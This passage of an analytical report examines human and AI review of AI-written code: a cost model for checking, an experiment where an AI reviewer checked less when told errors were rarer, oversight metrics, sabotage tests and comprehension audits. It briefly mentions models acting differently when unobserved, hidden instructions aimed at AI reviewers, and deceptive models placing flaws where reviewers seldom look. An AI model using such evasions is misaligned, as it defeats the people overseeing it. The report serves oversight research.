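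In both cases, 0.85% of drafts contain an escaped defect. As the AI improves, the worker saves time by checking less, and the finished work gets no better until the error rate drops below the threshold. This may explain the flat revert rate at the company with the PR target, although a flat rate has several other explanations.

In this model, trusting the AI too much loses more time than it saves. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%. The worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but ten times as many defects escape, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

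The model assumes that workers count all the time an error will take up later, even when it is someone else's time, but reviewers often don't. If a reviewer cares about only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, and a 10% error rate no longer seems worth any checking. The model also leaves out the review queue. If overload makes each of the reviewer's minutes twice as valuable, the threshold roughly doubles, and so does the share of drafts with an escaped defect. Either change would make review less strict, even if reviewers were diligent and well informed.

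People need evidence that the error rate is below the threshold before they stop checking. For a threshold of 0.85%, Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires 352 audited drafts with no defects. The stakes may be much higher at an AI company. If an escaped defect took up 1,000 hours instead of 10, about 36,000 clean audits would be needed. These audits also assume that the AI works the same way when nobody is checking, which is risky to assume of models that can often recognize a test.

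Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more when errors were more common. However, it switched abruptly between checking almost nothing and checking nearly everything, while the formula predicts a gradual change. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

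The test used one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it doesn't show how people behave. It is more relevant to companies that have one AI review another's code, since an AI reviewer might also check less of the code when it predicts the code is good.

### Ending routine review or requiring it

*The End of Code Review* contains the most complete argument for ending mandatory human review. It claims that agents can already serve every purpose of review more cheaply, from finding defects to explaining the code to colleagues. It also argues that having agents write code while people review it is unworkable, because people can't keep up and will approve code that merely looks right. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that a person step in only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky. The process would rely more on tests and written specifications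 to show that the code is correct.

The proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. StrongDM goes further and bans human review. By contrast, OWASP and Debian require human review of every PR, for security as well as accountability.

The paper's prediction that people will approve AI-written code too easily has some support, since silent approvals multiplied at the company with the PR target. Its claim that agents are good enough to take over is weaker. That claim relies largely on how well agents solve programming tasks, but writing a fix that passes the tests is a different skill from noticing a fault in someone else's change. The best tools in Pereira and colleagues' test found about a third of the bugs, though newer models probably do better.

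The paper proposes catching more defects by using several AI reviewers and merging a change only when they all approve it. If each of three reviewers independently catches a third of the faults, together they catch 70% (1 − (2/3)³). If all three miss the same faults, they still catch only a third. Different models trained on similar data will probably fall somewhere in between. False alarms also add up. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, three independent reviewers will hold up 27% of them. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, and that no one has fully solved this problem.

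A rule that requires a human to review every change has a different weakness, because it guarantees coverage but not reading time. With the volume of changes at 3.1 times its old level and the number of reviewers at 1.5 times, raising coverage from 89% to 100% would leave 43% of the old time for each review. A 30-minute review would shrink to 13 minutes. With the same total hours, reviewers could instead spend 65 minutes on each of the riskiest 20% of changes.

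Lijo's formula for finding defects gives a rough idea of which plan would catch more. If a serious fault takes 20 minutes to find on average, spending 13 minutes on every change would catch about 48% of serious faults. Spending 65 minutes on each change in the riskiest fifth would catch 96% of the serious faults in that fifth and none of the others, so it is the better plan if that fifth contains more than about half of all serious faults. The required share drops to 29% if faults take an hour to find on average and rises to 92% if they take five minutes, so the case for reading fewer changes more carefully is stronger when faults are harder to find.

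That case depends on knowing which changes are risky. Ordinary companies can learn this from past outages, but a deceptive model could hide something in a change that looked routine. Reviewing a random sample of routine changes as well would reduce this danger without requiring review of every change. Responsibility is harder to quantify. Someone who approves a change in a minute is formally accountable for it, which may be enough legally, but they may not know enough about the change to explain or repair it.

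### Measuring oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The paper's "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. The calculation from reviewers' hours covers only one part of a company's capacity for oversight. A company may leave that capacity unused to save money, and it may need more oversight if its models become more dangerous.

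Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. To find out which effect is larger, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the following four:

| Measure | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time use | Hours that researchers spend on each activity, including checking AI output, from software that classifies what is on their screens | Privacy, and mental effort that the software can't see |
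| Oversight retrospectives | For a random sample of AI output, what review it had, what defects people found, when, and how serious they were | Defects that nobody finds |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Staff may not follow the rules |
| Sabotage tests | How often the company's safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Tests in an isolated setting are less realistic |

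Most code review data don't include the average time spent reading each PR. Time-use data would provide it, as the hours spent reviewing AI-written code divided by the number of PRs. Chan and colleagues consider time use, along with permission lists, one of the easier measures of oversight for companies to start with.

Retrospectives would take the most work, but they could show how many faults get past each kind of review. Difficult changes get more review and also fail more often, so to compare the kinds of review fairly, a company would have to choose at random which low-risk changes get a closer look.

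Bodkin and colleagues object that these measures have no set limit. If review time per change falls by half, the company still has to decide whether that drop is too large, and it has commercial reasons to decide that it isn't.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose an alternative called a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The auditor chooses a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change in how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of commits or agent runs. The people who directed the work get short notice, then answer questions without AI help in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defense.

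The people in the group have to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their decisions, and be familiar with the results. At least one of them has to be able to answer questions about every important aspect. They don't have to explain why the resulting AI model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

If the group fails, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the group shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. The audit would thus restore some of the slowing effect that review loses when people stop reading closely.

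Auditing a random sample of contributions takes less time than auditing all of them. If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 when only one in 20 would. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setup. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,000 auditor hours, which a large AI company could easily afford if it could find enough qualified auditors.

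The pilot would not prove that the audits work. If nearly everyone passed, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which from the results. Staff could also study after getting notice of an audit, so the notice period has to be short. A team can explain its code convincingly and still have missed a hidden fault in it, so audits can't replace the search for defects.

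The audits would also need some independence from the company that pays for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

### How far commercial data carry over

Reviewers' hours limit how much code people can review at AI companies, as they do at any other employer. AI companies probably also face the same pressure to loosen review, although Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so its engineers may have less reason to rush approvals than those at the company with the PR target. The percentages are much less likely to apply to AI companies. They have better models before anyone else and can afford to run many automated reviewers, so the share of their code that people review may fall faster than at other firms, but they may also miss fewer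 ordinary bugs.

Pull requests are also only part of the work that needs checking. Researchers at AI companies decide which experiments to run, interpret results and monitor training runs. An agent doing these tasks can make mistakes without writing any faulty code. A company could have people review every pull request and still know little about how its agents reached their conclusions.

Faults in AI research code may be harder to notice than faults in commercial software. When a customer-support platform breaks, customers complain and engineers can trace the problem. A mistake in the code that scores a model's answers may make the next model slightly less honest without causing an outage or prompting a bug report. Revert and incident rates would not rise, so the mildly reassuring quality data from commercial companies are a poor guide to the quality of AI research code.

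The commercial studies also measure how well people find accidental mistakes, not sabotage. A model trying to hide a flaw could put it where reviewers seldom look, and the flaw might take much longer to find than an accidental bug of the same size.

The public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues analyzed are more relevant to forecasts of human oversight because they belong to organizations that develop AI. But these organizations choose what to publish, and their private training code may get more or less review than their public tools. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes measures of whether its staff understand what its agents produce.
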